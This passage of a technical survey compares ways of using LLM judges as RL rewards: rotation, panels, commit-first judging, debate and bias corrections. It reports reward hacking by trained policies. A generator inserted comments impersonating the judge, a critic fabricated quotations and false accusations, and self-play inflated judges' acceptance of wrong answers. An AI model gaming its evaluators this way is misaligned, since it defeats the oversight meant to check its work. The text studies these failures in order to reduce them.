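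The shared part appears to be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

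*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, among ten open-weight judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Averaging three equally accurate judges would reduce the spread of their errors by 31% at this correlation and 23% at the higher one, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Neither study tested answers that all come from one policy, for which the correlations may differ.

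### Rotation

Rotation uses one judge at a time, so it takes no more computation per answer than using a single judge throughout. In a plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer's reward multiplies the change that would make the answer more probable. If one of K judges, picked at random, scores each prompt's answers, the expected change is the same as if the reward were the average of all K scores. An answer that gets 0.8 from one judge and 0.4 from another has the same average influence as one that always gets 0.6. Compared with averaging the scores, rotation only adds noise, because each update depends on a single judge.

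Hiding from the policy which judge will score its answer gives no special protection against tricks that exploit the judges. The policy still gets the full reward each time for a trick that works on every judge, and a third of it on average for a trick that works on one judge in three.

Averaging judges from different families helps only if their preferences differ, as the earlier example of two equally good phrasings shows. There, a judge that would use the first phrasing 80% of the time raised the policy's use of it from 60% to 86%. If two more judges join, one that would use it 50% of the time and one that would use it 20% of the time, the three preferences cancel out and the policy stays at 60%. But if the three judges would use it 80%, 80% and 50% of the time, the policy's share still rises to 79%.

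GRPO changes the calculation because it standardises the scores within each group. Under rotation, GRPO standardises each judge's scores separately, and the policy learns from the average of the results. A panel normally averages the raw scores first. In this invented example, judge A sees large differences in quality between four answers, while judge B finds them almost equal but slightly prefers the phrasing of the last two:

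| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Advantage from the panel's average | Average advantage under rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.02 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.52 | −0.97 | 0 |

Judge B's preference has almost no effect in the panel, but in rotation it counts as much as judge A's assessment of quality. On average, rotation neither raises nor lowers the probability of answer 4, even though that answer is poor. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the two methods would again be equivalent in expectation.

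A panel can also standardise each judge's scores before adding them. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses GDPO, an algorithm of this kind, to combine several reward functions while training a judge. Applied to judges from several families, GDPO would give each judge equal weight, as rotation does, but with less noise.

Whichever method developers use, a single judge should score all the answers in a group. Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers, and a lenient judge gives two of them 0.7 while a strict judge gives the others 0.4. GRPO then assigns advantages of +1 and −1 that reflect only which judge scored each answer. If judges are assigned at random, these advantages average out over many prompts, but they can obscure real differences in quality.

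How often developers switch judges also matters. If they switch after every prompt, the policy is trained against a mixture of judges throughout. If they switch every few hundred steps instead, the policy can adapt to each judge in turn, and its final behavior may depend on which judge came last. Rotation also leaves fewer models to serve as held-out judges.

The closest existing practice changes the prompt instead of the judge. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training models to use tools, can draw a judge prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to a fixed one. This might make it harder for a policy to exploit one prompt's wording, but it wouldn't remove the judge's preference for outputs from its own family. The judge is also intended mainly for evaluation, not training. The case for rotating families therefore rests on the argument above.

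### Panels as the source of reward

Researchers combined reward models before language-model judges became common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that training cautiously against several reward models reduced over-optimisation. More recent experiments use panels of language-model judges from different families.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by GRPO on medical and science questions. A judge used a rubric to give each answer one overall rating. The researchers first trained the policy against each of five judges separately, then against pairs of judges. GPT-4o-mini graded the resulting policies on HealthBench. Because it had also supplied the reward in some runs, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, which had supplied none, grade many of the same answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the untrained policy at 0.257.

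| Judge or judges in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | |
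| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The Qwen judge, the only one from the policy's family, ranked fourth of the five single judges. Its low rank doesn't show that sharing a family made it worse, because the judges also differ in ability and strictness, and the unrelated Gemini judge did worse. None of the pairs included the Qwen judge, so the experiment didn't test whether a panel dilutes a same-family preference.

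A plain average of the Gemini and DeepSeek ratings produced a policy between those trained on either judge alone. The best result came from combining two changes. The first weights each judge by its confidence, which the researchers calculate from the probabilities the judge gives to the ratings 1 to 5:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the rating)

If one judge is certain of a 5 and the other is split evenly between 3 and 5, their confidences are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 5 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 1.5, or 4.67, compared with 4.5 for a plain average.

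The second change drops disputed answers. When the two ratings differ by more than a threshold (1.2 points on the five-point scale for the medical runs), the answer's reward is replaced with the average reward of the group's undisputed answers. Its advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on the update. This can reduce errors particular to one judge, but it doesn't catch errors that both judges share, because those don't make the ratings differ.

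One disputed answer concerned a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override the refusal, but the policy wrote that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave this answer 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek judge gave it 1.96. Across four runs with these two judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers, so the rule mostly removed answers that the more lenient judge had overrated.

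The two changes seem to work only together. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, dropping disputed answers without confidence weighting gave a score of 0.295, lower than with either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied all the reward and DeepSeek only identified disputes, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 from using GPT-4o-mini alone.

The size of the gain is uncertain. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, dropping 2% of answers lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while dropping 5% raised it to 0.330. There is no obvious reason for such similar rules to have opposite effects, so results may vary considerably between training runs. The intervals Liu and colleagues report for HealthBench account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. They repeated training five times for the science questions, where the best pair scored 41.2% and the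 best single judge 40.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The main result held under the second grader, with the best pair still first by about two points. Not all the other results held. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair, with disputed answers dropped, scored below DeepSeek alone.

The regrading also hints that policies drift towards what their own judge scores highly. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1 points when GLM replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and another trained against GPT-4o lost 5.1. Policies trained against DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen lost only 0.7 to 2.0. Qwen policies may therefore have learned something that GPT judges score higher than GLM does, even though Qwen and GPT are different families. The best pair lost only 0.9 points although it included GPT-4o-mini, so adding DeepSeek may have limited this effect. But the Gemini and DeepSeek pair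 lost 2.5 points without a GPT judge, which makes the pattern less clear.

Zhou tested a stricter panel in the self-play experiments on school mathematics. An answer from the Qwen3-4B policy passed only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted it. Training raised the pass rate for wrong answers from 41% to 73% without changing accuracy. By the end, the panel accepted correct answers only six percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 36 points.

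A held-out judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 56% of the policy's wrong answers before this training and 85% afterwards. When approval must be unanimous, a wrong answer earns reward only if it fools all three judges, and such errors are more likely to fool a fourth. The held-out judge was another Qwen model, so part of the increase could also be family-specific drift.

The panel was still stricter than the policy judging itself, which ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers on the same test questions. But a stricter judge doesn't help a policy learn if the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

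These results are compatible with those from *Judging the Judges*. Dropping a disputed answer leaves its probability roughly unchanged, whereas the unanimity rule counts it as a failure and makes the policy more likely to give answers that no judge disputes. The medical experiment also had no answer key, so if its policies learned errors that all judges share, both GPT-4o-mini and GLM would have overrated the resulting answers. The mathematics result is therefore the stronger evidence about whether panels prevent reward hacking, although it covers only one kind of task and one strict rule.

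### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to solve a problem independently isn't enough. Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that the policy had learned through self-play. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing and could accept only a match. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

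The improvement comes from what it takes to fool the judge. A judge that scores an answer directly can accept any solution that looks plausible. A commit-first judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has reached the same wrong answer itself. If the judge's answer is truly independent of the policy's, then:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong

Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of these problems, so its false-positive rate would be at most about 7% if it solved them independently. It would be lower still because two wrong answers often differ. If the judge's mistakes matched the policy's one time in six, the rate would be about 1.2%. The observed rate of 71.9% is about ten times the limit, which shows that the policy's answer was influencing the judge even when the judge was told to solve the problem independently.

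A judge can also solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and Zhou used this version as a training reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With a Gemma policy and a Qwen judge, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%. The reward prevented the inflation in both cases, but the policies' accuracy hardly changed.

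The judge that solved the problem first may have done better partly because it could reason for longer. In the Gemma experiments, it could write 2,048 tokens and had extended reasoning turned on, while the judge that scored answers directly could write only 256 tokens.

Commit-first judging works only if the judge can solve the task. When Zhou used judges to choose among 16 programs, committing to a solution first reduced the judge-truth gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that can be matched automatically, such as numbers. Two correct programs can look quite different, and two good pieces of medical advice may share few words, so a judge would have to decide whether they agree, and that decision could itself be biased.

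The last condition is that the judge and the policy mustn't make the same mistakes, and a same-family judge threatens this condition more than the others. Suppose the policy gets 20 of 100 problems wrong and the judge gets 7 wrong, so the judge is 93% accurate however much their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will fail on only one or two of the policy's 20, and its wrong answer will seldom match the policy's. If all 7 of the judge's mistakes fall among the policy's 20 and the answers match, the judge will accept 7 of the 20 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 35%.

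Zhou's experiments didn't show this problem even when the same model was both policy and judge, but they were unlikely to. The policy had extended reasoning turned off, so it made many mistakes that the same model avoids as a judge, when it works through the problem. In ordinary training, where the policy also reasons at length, the remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones the judge would make too. Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B scored a smaller Qwen model generously, which is consistent with this concern.

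A frozen same-family judge that answers first would then reward the policy for reproducing the judge's own mistakes. This resembles the majority-vote reward studied by He et al., except that the target stays fixed during training. Using a judge from another family that also answers first could reduce the overlap in mistakes, but if that judge solves far fewer problems than the related one, the reward could get worse.

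Having the judge answer first can also take little compute. If the judge solves each question without seeing the policy's answers, it has to do so only once, however many answers the policy writes.

### Debate

When there is no reference answer to compare against, a second model can help the judge by pointing out flaws. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the Gemini policy and weaker Gemini judge whose training had led to reward hacking when the judge had no such help. The policy model acted as both a generator, which wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

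Debate raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, to 74.7%, which closed 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training these comments appeared in almost every answer. Under debate, it didn't learn to do this, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

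The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply made up for some of the judge's weakness.

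Other ways of involving a second answer or critic didn't work as well. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than showing it one. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, so training the critic alongside the generator seems to matter. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training data went to writing solutions.

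The policy, critic and judge were all Gemini models, so the experiment shows that developers can reduce reward hacking without using a model from another family. It doesn't show whether debate reduces self-preference. A critic from the same family might miss a mistake that it shares with the policy, and a related judge might accept the wrong solution even if the critic objected. The critic can also point to something definite in mathematics, which may not be possible in a dispute over tone or style.

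### Corrections tested only during evaluation

Other methods try to correct the judge's preference directly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges compare answers of similar quality. The judge chose a winner on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately instead of giving an overall verdict, and the answer that won on most of these criteria was the winner. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models with a strong preference for their own answers. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly.

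In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pull ten judges' ratings of competing models towards the group's consensus. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards they ranged from 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But this method can't remove a bias that most of the judges share, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it might even reinforce one.

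Neither study trained a policy on the corrected verdicts. To help under GRPO, a correction would have to change how the judge ranks answers from the same policy, not only how it compares its own answers with other models'. It would also have to keep working after the policy adapted to it.
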